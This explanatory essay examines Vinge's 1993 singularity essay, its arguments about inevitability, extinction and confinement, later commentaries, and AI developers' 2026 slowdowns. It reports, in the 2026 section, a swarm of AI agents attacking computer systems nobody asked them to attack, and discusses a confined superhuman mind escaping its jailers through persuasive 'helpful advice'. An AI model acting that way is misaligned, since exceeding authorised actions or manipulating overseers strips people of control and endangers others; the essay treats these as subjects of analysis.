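# Human extinction and transcendence in Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay

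## Vinge's 1993 essay and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than any human emerge and take over further progress. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the idea in March 1993 in a talk at a NASA symposium in Ohio. In the written version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans themselves would become the superhuman beings, though he remarked that from one angle this looked a lot like the worst outcome.

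### Vinge and the VISION-21 symposium

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Vinge, Vernor*. By 1993 he had been writing about the singularity for ten years, starting with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He followed it in 1986 with the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a murder mystery set on an Earth that an evolving humanity has long since left behind. His next novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, shared the 1993 Hugo Award, science fiction's top prize.

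VISION-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland. Its members thought that everyday engineering rewarded people for perfecting existing technology, and they wanted somewhere to discuss technologies that did not exist yet. Their symposium, cosponsored by the Ohio Aerospace Institute, met on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organizers say they wanted to gather people interested in "speculative far-term concepts", and that they chose four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two different fields. The four included Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to the catalogue entry for the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium was meant to cover the sciences and technologies that space exploration and development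 would require "over the next thousand years", but Vinge told the audience that the human era would end in about thirty years.

Vinge's paper is the first of the featured talks in the proceedings, on pages 11 to 22. Its subtitle is *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. In the abstract, Vinge asks, "Is such progress avoidable?" and, if it is not, "can events be guided so that we may survive?" He promises some possible answers and "some further dangers". He never says what would count as surviving. It might mean that biological humans go on living or that humans go on as something else, and much of what he hopes for later in the essay is survival only in the second, looser sense.

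### The argument in four parts

The opening section, "What is The Singularity?", introduces most of the essay's terms. Vinge defines the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He notes that John von Neumann had already used the word, in a remark paraphrased by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about accelerating technology approaching some "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, but Vinge considers superhuman intelligence, meaning intelligence greater than a human's, essential to the Singularity. Without it, he thinks, faster progress would bring only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

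He sees four routes to it:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Humans are part of what results from every route on the list except the first, machine AI. This is why Vinge can treat the same event as both replacing humanity and elevating it, and why the choice of route matters so much to him later on.

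Vinge extrapolated his forecast from computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years given in the abstract ended in 2023. He added notes to the essay in 2003, which appear in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), and in them he judged the range of 2005 to 2030 still reasonable.

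To explain why one superhuman mind would change everything, Vinge draws on the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo every human at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

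Vinge thought Good had identified the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be a tool for humans, any more than humans are tools for rabbits. He uses an analogy from evolution to suggest the speed involved. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge does not estimate how much harder each improvement in intelligence might be than the one before, though the idea of a runaway depends on that.

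The Post-Human era follows the Singularity, perhaps within a month or two, perhaps within a day or two. Humans are then no longer the most capable minds, but the term leaves open whether any humans remain. They might all be dead, they might live on unaltered under the protection of more capable minds, or they might have become those minds themselves.

The opening is mostly excited in tone and turns uneasy only at the end. Vinge admits that, despite his "rampant technological optimism", he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events "from one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". A thousand years was also the symposium's chosen time span.

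The next part, "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", is the darkest of the four. Vinge allows that the Singularity may never happen. Hardware would then level off, and people would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end. If the Singularity can happen, however, he believes that competition will bring it about and that nobody will be able to confine the resulting minds safely.

In discussing that last claim, Vinge distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity. He asks the reader to imagine being confined at home, with only limited data access to jailers who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the jailers' time. Vinge argues that, given years to plan, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape. He calls this kind of mind, human in character but much faster, weakly superhuman. Strong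 superhumanity would be a difference in kind that extra speed alone could not produce. To illustrate the distinction, he asks whether even "a thousand years of doggy living" could give a dog with an enormously sped-up mind any human insight.

Vinge clearly expects that speeding up a dog's mind would not make it a human one, and it is hard to disagree. But his argument also needs it to be possible for something to stand above people as people stand above dogs. The example doesn't show that, and Vinge concedes that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He adds that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then sped up might be different. This matters for any human who hopes to become strongly superhuman, because on Vinge's account a faster version of a person is only weakly superhuman. The person would have to be rebuilt, and one may then ask whether the result is still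 the same person.

Vinge argues that the singularity can be neither prevented nor contained, then asks how bad the Post-Human era could be. He answers "pretty bad," writing that physical extinction is possible and may not be the scariest possibility. Yet he ends this part with limited hope. He writes that humans are the initiators and that even the largest avalanche starts from small things, so people have some freedom to set the initial conditions, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

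In his 2003 notes, Vinge made that hope depend on the speed of the transition to superhuman control. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes just a few hundred hours, and he thought that planning for one would be very difficult. He said the avalanche in the 1993 essay was a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and leaves room for forethought and experiment.

In the third part of his essay, Vinge looks to what he calls intelligence amplification, or IA, for a good way to influence the singularity. IA would reach superhuman intelligence by joining humans to computers and networks, whereas AI would build a separate mind. He believed IA was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. For example, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought IA would be easier than AI,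 because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His suggested projects include teams of people and programs working on problems normally left to machines alone, chess tournaments open to such teams, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. The most radical would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. When he reread Good's 1965 paper for the notes, he found that Good had anticipated him here too, suggesting human-machine symbiosis as an intermediate step and even mixed chess teams.

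Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would offer a clearly safer approach to the singularity, since it lets humans take part in "a kind of transcendence", but he ended up sure only that it might give more options. Amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than theirs because it would not carry the evolutionary history that makes humans see competition as deadly.

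In the fourth part, "Strong Superhumanity and the Best We Can Ask for", Vinge supposes that people could have the Singularity exactly as they wished. The first wish he names is for humans to become their own successors. But strongly superhuman minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, so the separate, lasting self that wanted to survive may no longer exist. Vinge doubts that good and evil, as people now understand them, apply to such an era, and he closes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's statement that God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond human comprehension.

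### The magazine version and the reprint

The essay reached a wider public through Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who guest-edited the summer issue of *Whole Earth Review* (1993). Brand writes in his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) that the idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, and that he invited Vinge to write about his current views. Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject. He then revised it and sent it to Brand, and it ran in the winter issue.

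Vinge described the magazine text as "slightly changed", which is fair for the two outcomes. The sentence naming physical extinction is identical in the NASA proceedings, the magazine and the 2013 reprint, and his wishes for the best case differ by only a few words. But the magazine version of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) cuts some of the surrounding text. After the extinction passage, it omits the remark that some human-equivalent minds, put to work on signal processing, would be "more like whales than humans". It also omits the Meta-Golden Rule, a principle Vinge credited to Good, which is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge restored the rule in his 2003 notes, directly after the extinction passage, but did not restore the remark about whales.

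In the NASA text, just before the extinction passage, Vinge daydreams of a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and admits that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. The magazine text omits both the daydream and the admission, and changes the best case from "a place unending" to "a time unending". Vinge also dropped the question "Which is the valid viewpoint?", which in the NASA text comes between his remark that the best case resembles the worst and his suggestion that the new era won't fit the old categories of good and evil. Without the question, the reader has less of a pause in which to expect a verdict.

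The *Whole Earth Review* version has no abstract either, and its title is just *Technological Singularity*. Outside the NASA subtitle and abstract, Vinge uses the verb "survive" only once, when he hopes the universe will survive. The magazine's readers therefore got Vinge's discussion of extinction and transcendence without the question about survival that he had first meant it to answer.

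## What the end of the human era means, and why Vinge thought it unavoidable

The second sentence of Vinge's abstract reads, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He never defines the human era, and he doesn't say who or what ends it. Readers could take the sentence in at least four ways:

- Loss of first place: humans are no longer the most capable minds.
- Extinction: humans die out.
- Demotion: humans live on in a lowered position, much as animals now live among people.
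- Transformation: humans turn into something else.

When Vinge predicts the end of the human era, he claims only that humans will lose their dominant position. Later in the essay he describes the Singularity as "the passing of humankind from center stage", though he adds that this is not the whole problem. He gave a similar explanation in a 1995 *Wired* interview, saying in a passage collected by Elon University that the closest analogy is "the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom". That analogy leaves humanity's fate largely open, because when humans rose, some species died out, people domesticated others, and many carried on much as before.

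He is more guarded about the other three. He calls extinction "one possibility" and describes demotion with "would" and "might", reasoning from how people treat animals. Transformation appears as a wish, after the words "Suppose we could tailor the Singularity". He gave it more prominence seventeen years later in his lecture notes, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), where he calls it plausible that people will "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

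Vinge thought people might become superhuman through their links to computers. The most capable minds would then belong to people who were born human, and humanity would have lost first place only if those people no longer counted as human. His prediction that the human era will end therefore holds on all four of his routes to the Singularity only if "human" means something close to "unaltered human".

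Four imagined cases help to separate these meanings.

| Case | Human bodies | Minds descended from human minds | Personal continuity | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | No | No | No | No |
| Everyone lives under benevolent machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though people might seem to be in charge |
| Everyone gradually accepts enhancement until no unaltered human remains | Altered, perhaps eventually abandoned | Yes | Disputed | Only if enhanced people count as human |
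| Human-like minds run as parts of larger ones | No | Only if their makers copied them from people | Doubtful even then | No |

Unaltered humans are no longer dominant in any row, so Vinge's prediction would come true in all four cases, but the cases have little else in common. Killing and enhancement would both leave no unaltered humans, though enhancement need not involve any violence. Under benevolent machines, everyone survives as the person they were and loses only control. In his version of this case, Vinge hoped that the people who stayed behind might have "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", conceding that they would not really be masters. In the last row, human-like minds serve as components, which is close to what he thought might be scarier than extinction.

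Whether people can "survive" the Singularity, as his abstract asks, depends on which column the reader cares about.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He writes that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so compelling that forbidding the advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He cites Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* as an example of such a ban, where the law forbids machines made in the form of the human mind.

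This argument was new in 1993. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a historical critique of claims that advanced AI is bound to transform society, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that Vinge was already sure of the Singularity in 1983. He thought then that nobody could yet predict the process leading to it, and that the process was "not important". Ten years later he relied on three mechanisms: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. His appeal to the last was a claim about how people behave.

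The reasoning is easiest to follow with two rival laboratories. A laboratory that continues takes the lead if its rival stops and avoids falling behind if its rival continues. Each therefore does better to continue whatever its rival does, so both continue, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Vinge's argument from competition explains well enough why a ban by one party would fail, but not why a ban on everyone would, since an enforced agreement changes what each side gains by carrying on. He has no separate argument for that case and assumes that somebody will always stay outside the agreement or break it. This was a fair assumption in 1993, because he thought much of the relevant work was ordinary improvement of networks and interfaces by people who did not see where it led, and governments would struggle to ban work like that.

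The argument also has an internal difficulty, because a competitor gains from a machine only by keeping control of it, and Vinge insists that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool. A government that believed him would see little military advantage in building one. His essay contains a reply, though he doesn't present it as one. He expects the event that sets off the Singularity to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who will have thought they were "just tweaking some parameters". Each improvement before that event would still give a competitor an advantage, and nobody could tell in advance which improvement would set it off.

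### Confinement and built-in rules

Even if nobody can prevent superhuman machines, people might be able to keep them harmless. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He agreed that superhuman minds were coming and threatened the human position, but he thought people could restrict them physically or by rules and examine their results safely.

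Vinge argues that physical confinement would fail because a prisoner who thinks much faster than his jailers could talk his way out. He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but if it thought a million times faster than its jailers, three weeks would give it about 57,000 years of thinking. His objection depends on the jailers wanting advice and the prisoner wanting to leave. Jailers who asked for nothing would be safer, but they would have no reason to build the machine.

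Vinge has a different objection to rules, the best known of which are the writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid fictional robots to harm people. He argues that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would then favor the more dangerous models. He still finds the dream behind Asimov's laws wonderful: a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 percent of its time left over.

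So his case against rules rests entirely on his argument about competition. If all developers had to accept the same rules, none would lose by following them. His case against confinement would hold even if the world had only one laboratory and it was cautious.

### The avalanche

Yet Vinge still holds that people, because they initiate the Singularity, can make things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others". This seems to contradict what he has just argued.

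Vinge can hold both that the Singularity is inevitable and that people have some freedom if the inevitability concerns whether it comes and the freedom concerns how. A loaded slope will avalanche sooner or later, but where and when it gives way may determine who is caught below. In this image, people have freedom only before the avalanche begins.

Competition, as Vinge describes it, also limits how far anyone can steer the way the singularity happens. If rivals will abandon safety rules that reduce their ability, they will abandon any other precaution that does the same. Only precautions that don't reduce ability, or that bring an advantage of their own, could last. This may be why the essay turns next to intelligence amplification. Commercial customers were already paying for parts of it, such as portable interfaces, so competitors would have reason to pursue it without being forced, even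 though Vinge could not show that it was safer.

### If machines cannot think

Vinge's claim is conditional, and he takes seriously the chance that the Singularity cannot happen. He cites the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as critics of machine intelligence. He also describes a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Participants mostly agreed that minds could exist in something other than biology but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case those computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

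A gap of that size would not by itself rule out the Singularity. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand would take about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion about fifty. Vinge's scenario therefore requires the doubling to stop. He suggests this would happen in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work that each new generation of hardware required. Some machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up".

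Vinge took the picture of a golden age without further progress from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) is subtitled *A View of the End of Progress*. Stent acknowledged on page 137 that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections. Vinge therefore treats the golden age and the singularity as alternatives, though in his best case he asks for both at once, "a golden age that also involved progress". He gives curiously little attention to the advantage of Stent's golden age, which is the only future in the essay in which humans keep first place. A reader who cared most about human control might well prefer it.

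Fisher and Severini add a possibility that Vinge leaves out, a steady state in which new ideas roughly match obstacles to innovation and technology keeps improving, but not at a runaway pace. It lies between stagnation, where obstacles multiply faster than ideas, and a singularity, where ideas outpace obstacles by a growing margin. They also cite economists' estimates that research productivity may be halving about every thirteen years, which would make runaway progress harder to sustain. If the steady state is possible, progress could continue even if the Singularity never arrives.

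In 2007, Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. By 2010 he was calling the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future. This is a weaker claim than saying it will happen, since it allows for other outcomes and for a catastrophe that comes first.

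### Does believing in the race cause it?

Fisher and Severini class Vinge's position as "strong transformationalism", the view that technology will inevitably transform humanity. They contrast it with the "weak" version held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers such a transformation likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The "strong" label fits Vinge's sentence about competition better than his whole essay, in which he also expresses doubts about hardware.

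Fisher and Severini's main criticism is that belief in inevitability reinforces itself. Companies and states that think artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task) is coming regardless will race to build it first. The two argue that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The critics credit Vinge with noticing the competitive pressure first, and their criticism doesn't refute him, because a self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true. But the criticism changes the kind of fact his argument rests on. If the race depends on what competitors believe about one another, evidence, law or a trusted agreement could change those beliefs. Vinge had some sympathy with this worry, and warned in 1998 that calling something both "good" and "inevitable" persuades people whether or not it is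 either.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 were something like a test of the competition argument. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared AI development to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had not formally agreed to slow down.

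In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". That same month Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work before models reached critical levels of capability.

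Anthropic then postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. In a later essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay.

On a strict reading of Vinge, two leading competitors should not have held back when rivals could have gained on them and no law required it. But both pauses were temporary, and a Chinese-language article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. The same article cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that slowing down suits the laboratories anyway, because each new model costs much more than the last. If he is right,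 the pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem.

The companies' stated reasons are closer to Vinge's views than their actions were. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on human choices. Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. Vinge reached very nearly the same position in his avalanche comparison.

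Amodei also has an answer to the problem of nudges that cost too much. He wants a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so other companies copy them out of self-interest. He says he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them to go elsewhere. The critic thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead by example, and that this leads others to race too.

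Neither company thinks that example will be enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's view that a single firm that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation, and proposes, among other measures, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It asked for shared standards, which would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Both companies are trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs, which they would hardly need to do if they felt free to stop alone.

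OpenAI went further than Vinge thought any competitor would. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (the last column of the table above), though it has not yet had to make that choice.

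Vinge supposed that every government might fear the Singularity and still fail to stop it. That scenario remains untested, because governments in 2026 were less frightened than he had imagined. The alarm came from developers, while President Donald Trump was skeptical of their calls to slow down and declined to slow development. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the equipment that AI runs on, also disagreed with the developers, UA.News reports. Competition law was another obstacle, since it might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

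His assumption that "someone else will get them first" is easier to examine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind American ones. They save effort by learning from American models and methods, and it estimates that they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six months, the Chinese ones would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. On these estimates, a leader can slow down for a while without losing first place. The estimates don't cover what would happen if the leader stopped for good, in which case its followers would progress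 more slowly but could still develop the technology.

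## Physical extinction, and what Vinge thought might be scarier

Vinge gives one sentence to the death of humanity. After arguing that nobody can prevent or confine the Singularity, he writes, "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility." He does not say what would kill people, how long it would take, whether any mind would intend it, or how likely it is. The word "physical" limits the claim to human bodies. Something resembling a human mind could outlast them, and the fate he then ranks as possibly worse depends on that survival.

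Vinge quotes a remark of Eric Drexler's about nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, where a reader might expect him to explain how extinction would happen. Drexler's remark was that, given all that such technology could do, perhaps governments would simply decide that they "no longer need citizens". Vinge introduces it with "Or", as if it restated his own sentence, but Drexler was describing a different danger, in which human governments are in charge and the machines obey them. Governments tolerate their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, work and fight. A government whose machines met these needs would lose a selfish reason for keeping its population alive.

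The remark ends in an exclamation mark and may have been half a joke, but it fits Vinge's prediction earlier in the essay that automation will take over higher and higher jobs until productive work belongs to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He treats this unemployment as a symptom of the approaching Singularity and never connects it with extinction. He came closer in 1998, when he observed that such a slide would raise the question of who, or what, was getting the economic return. But people don't die just because they are economically useless. Governments look after children and the very old, who produce little, though usually because other citizens insist on it, and Drexler's scenario requires a state in which nobody is left who can.

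### The argument from animals

Vinge argues the rest of his case by analogy. He asks the reader to think of the different ways people relate to animals, and concedes that "some of the crude physical abuses are implausible, yet....", leaving the sentence unfinished. Presumably a superhuman mind would have no reason to eat people or make them pull carts. Vinge cut the concession from the magazine version but kept the request to think about animals.

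He never sets the argument out, but it seems to run like this:

1. A superhuman mind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.
2. It would therefore act on purposes of its own, and it would be as far above people as people are above other animals.
3. People mostly deal with animals by using them or by paying them no attention.
4. So people should expect superhuman minds to use them or ignore them, and either could be fatal.

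The best thing about this argument is that it doesn't depend on malice. Farmers who drain a marsh can wipe out the frogs there, though they seldom have anything against them. Likewise, a superhuman mind needn't hate people to be dangerous to them.

The comparison with animals supports Vinge's claim that physical extinction is a possibility, which is all he claims, but it is weaker as a prediction because people treat animals in so many ways. The speaker in a Gresham College lecture (2026) uses several of these to think through possible futures with AI. Cats live alongside people but can leave or refuse. Pet reptiles make choices inside boundaries that someone else designed. Caged birds are safe but badly confined, and aquarium fish stay healthy only while the system around them remains benevolent and competent. Someone could accept every step of Vinge's argument and still expect any of these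 lives, or the frogs' fate.

The second step also doesn't follow from the first, because a mind can be nobody's tool and still care about others. Grown children are not their parents' tools, yet most of them care about their parents. Vinge has no account of what a superhuman mind wants, and he would need one to get from independence to indifference.

### Human-equivalent minds as components

"Yet physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility," Vinge continues. He supposes that a Post-Human world would still have plenty of jobs suited to a mind of about human ability. Some of these minds would run inside autonomous devices, and others would be "self-aware daemons in the lower functioning of larger sentients". In computing, a daemon is a program that does chores in the background, such as managing a printer's queue. Vinge imagines something with a person's intelligence and self-awareness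 doing this sort of work for a greater mind.

He takes the structure from *The Society of Mind* (1985), in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky explained a mind as many small agents, none intelligent by itself. Vinge thinks a strongly superhuman mind would probably have the same structure, "with some very competent components". His addition of self-aware components matters ethically, because such a component might have a life that goes well or badly, while Minsky's agents are too simple to be wronged.

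Vinge writes that some components would do nothing except digital signal processing, which means cleaning up and interpreting data such as sound or images. He compares these minds to whales, perhaps because whales depend so much on sound. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sidedness, a "dedication", that would put them in a mental hospital today.

Vinge doesn't explain why any of this might be scarier than extinction. One natural answer is that death ends whatever is bad in a life, while a component of a larger mind might go on indefinitely with no way out. But a component whose makers left it caring only about its task would not want a way out, and may be perfectly content. In that case its condition is bad because it has lost everything else that people care about and can't notice the loss, rather than because it suffers.

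This seems inconsistent with the pleasure Vinge takes, a few paragraphs earlier, in the dream of a willing slave, since a dedicated component is a willing slave too. The slave in the dream has nearly all its time free, though, while the component has nothing besides its work. The human in the dream is also the master, whereas here the slave is the one that resembles a human, and this difference probably matters more to his reaction.

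Vinge says that perhaps none of these creatures would be flesh-and-blood humans, though they might be "the closest things" to humans in their new environment. That leaves their origin open. Their makers might copy them from living people, model them loosely on human brains, or design them from scratch and reach human ability by coincidence. A reader of the essay could fear becoming one only if they were copies, and even then might doubt that the copy would be the same person. In the other cases nobody now alive would suffer this fate, so "scarier" has to mean that the world would be worse, regardless of who lived in it.

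The two fates could occur together. If no component is made of flesh and blood, every biological human could be dead as well. Vinge is then comparing extinction alone with extinction in a world where something like humanity is in service.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later explored a related worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He separates complexity from worth, which people sometimes assume evolution increases together, and describes dystopian scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization. Vinge's components would be an example. An observer who measured only intelligence would see a great success but wouldn't learn what the parts were like.

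### Bacteria, infrastructure and makers' values

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected short commentaries on the Singularity, and Vinge replied to them. Several are relevant to the animal analogy, although extinction was not their main subject.

Michael Nielsen thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would become a "Dominant AI", which he defined as one that seizes control of every area in which people regard their own dominance as important. Very intelligent beings may lack the inclination or the capacity to do so. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. In an example he called better but rather extreme, he noted that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance. A superintelligence might likewise want some niche that people do not seriously occupy, and would then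 have little incentive to dominate them. People might even harness parts of it, as they have harnessed the fungus that makes penicillin.

Vinge liked the example. He agreed that humans and superhumans could plausibly coexist in the same area, though people might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. Such a mind might also prefer to be somewhere quite different, such as the surface of a neutron star, where it could process data faster. He noted that Hans Moravec had a scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth while there is hard competition elsewhere. But Vinge added that there might, unfortunately, still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

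This is a good reply because people can survive by being uninteresting only if every superhuman mind within reach finds them uninteresting, including those that cannot get to a neutron star and need the same land and energy that people do. Even a third-rate superhuman could be far too powerful for people to resist. Stronger minds might hold it back, but they would need a reason to. Vinge's best candidate for that reason was Good's Meta-Golden Rule, which he admitted most of his friends didn't believe.

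Bacteria are also a comforting example because they are so unlike people. They are tiny, breed in hours and can live almost anywhere. Humans are large, breed slowly and need farmland. They have more in common with chimpanzees, which are faring much worse than bacteria.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that anyone who passed beyond human view would still depend on the people left behind. They would need physical necessities, and they would have to deal with everybody else to command physical power. If he was right, superhuman minds would have a practical reason to keep people alive, the same reason that Drexler's governments had lost. Vinge disagreed. He found it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need the people left behind. Neither man gave much evidence, and the answer probably depends on how quickly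 that infrastructure could be built. Factories and power plants take time to build, so the protection Benford described might be real at first and run out later.

By then Vinge himself had moved some way from the animal analogy. With his replies he included a short essay he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. It says that many people fear the Post-Human era because they reason from how humans treat animals, and that by this analogy they have "much to fear". He now preferred two other models, bacteria and corporations. Bacteria compete, but they also exchange genes across a wide range of types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, and what the losers know can often carry on at another firm. Vinge wrote that a world like that need not be cruel or one of "cold extinction".

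The 1996 essay describes something very like the components in the 1993 essay, but without the dread. Large minds form to work on hard problems and then break down into "smaller souls (perhaps of merely human size)" for jobs that call for mobility or have poor communications. This seems acceptable because membership changes. A small soul can rejoin a larger mind, whereas the dedicated mind in the 1993 essay has only one job, with no prospect of another. But Vinge's hopeful models apply to minds that are already in the network and have something to trade. An unaltered human outside it would be in much the same position as in the 1993 essay.

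Bostrom's 1998 commentary contains a more damaging objection, although he aimed it at the claim that nobody can predict the Post-Human era. He argued that people will create the superintelligence, or might even become it, so they should be able to influence its values. If its builders make no serious mistake, it will share their values. He saw no reason to think that any sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose a worthier goal, since that would be at most a law of human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could exist whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

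The animal analogy fails because rabbits did not design people. If they had, and had done it competently, people might pursue what rabbits want. A machine designed by humans could likewise be far beyond their control and still pursue the goals they intended.

The risk then depends on how easy it is to make a serious mistake. Vinge's arguments about surprise and competition both give reason for pessimism. Researchers could hardly take care in choosing the values of a mind they did not know they were making, and rivals would be tempted to skip that care. Even without a mistake in Bostrom's sense, a machine could be dangerous if it faithfully served a government that no longer needed its citizens.

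### Two states in the final hours

Vinge did once describe a scenario that might end with everyone dead. Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, had discussed physical disasters, and Vinge agreed with him that even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. But he thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments.

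Vinge asks the reader to imagine two states with military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever gets there first wins permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a final few hours in which they take very big risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he writes.

He doesn't say what the chances are. A state that expected to lose by morning might switch on an untested machine or give one control of its weapons. It might also attack its rival before the rival could finish, in which case humans would do the killing, possibly without a superhuman mind ever existing. Even so, the story gives a sequence of events with a motive for each step, which the 1993 sentence does not. The motive is the competition that Vinge had already used to argue that the Singularity was unavoidable.

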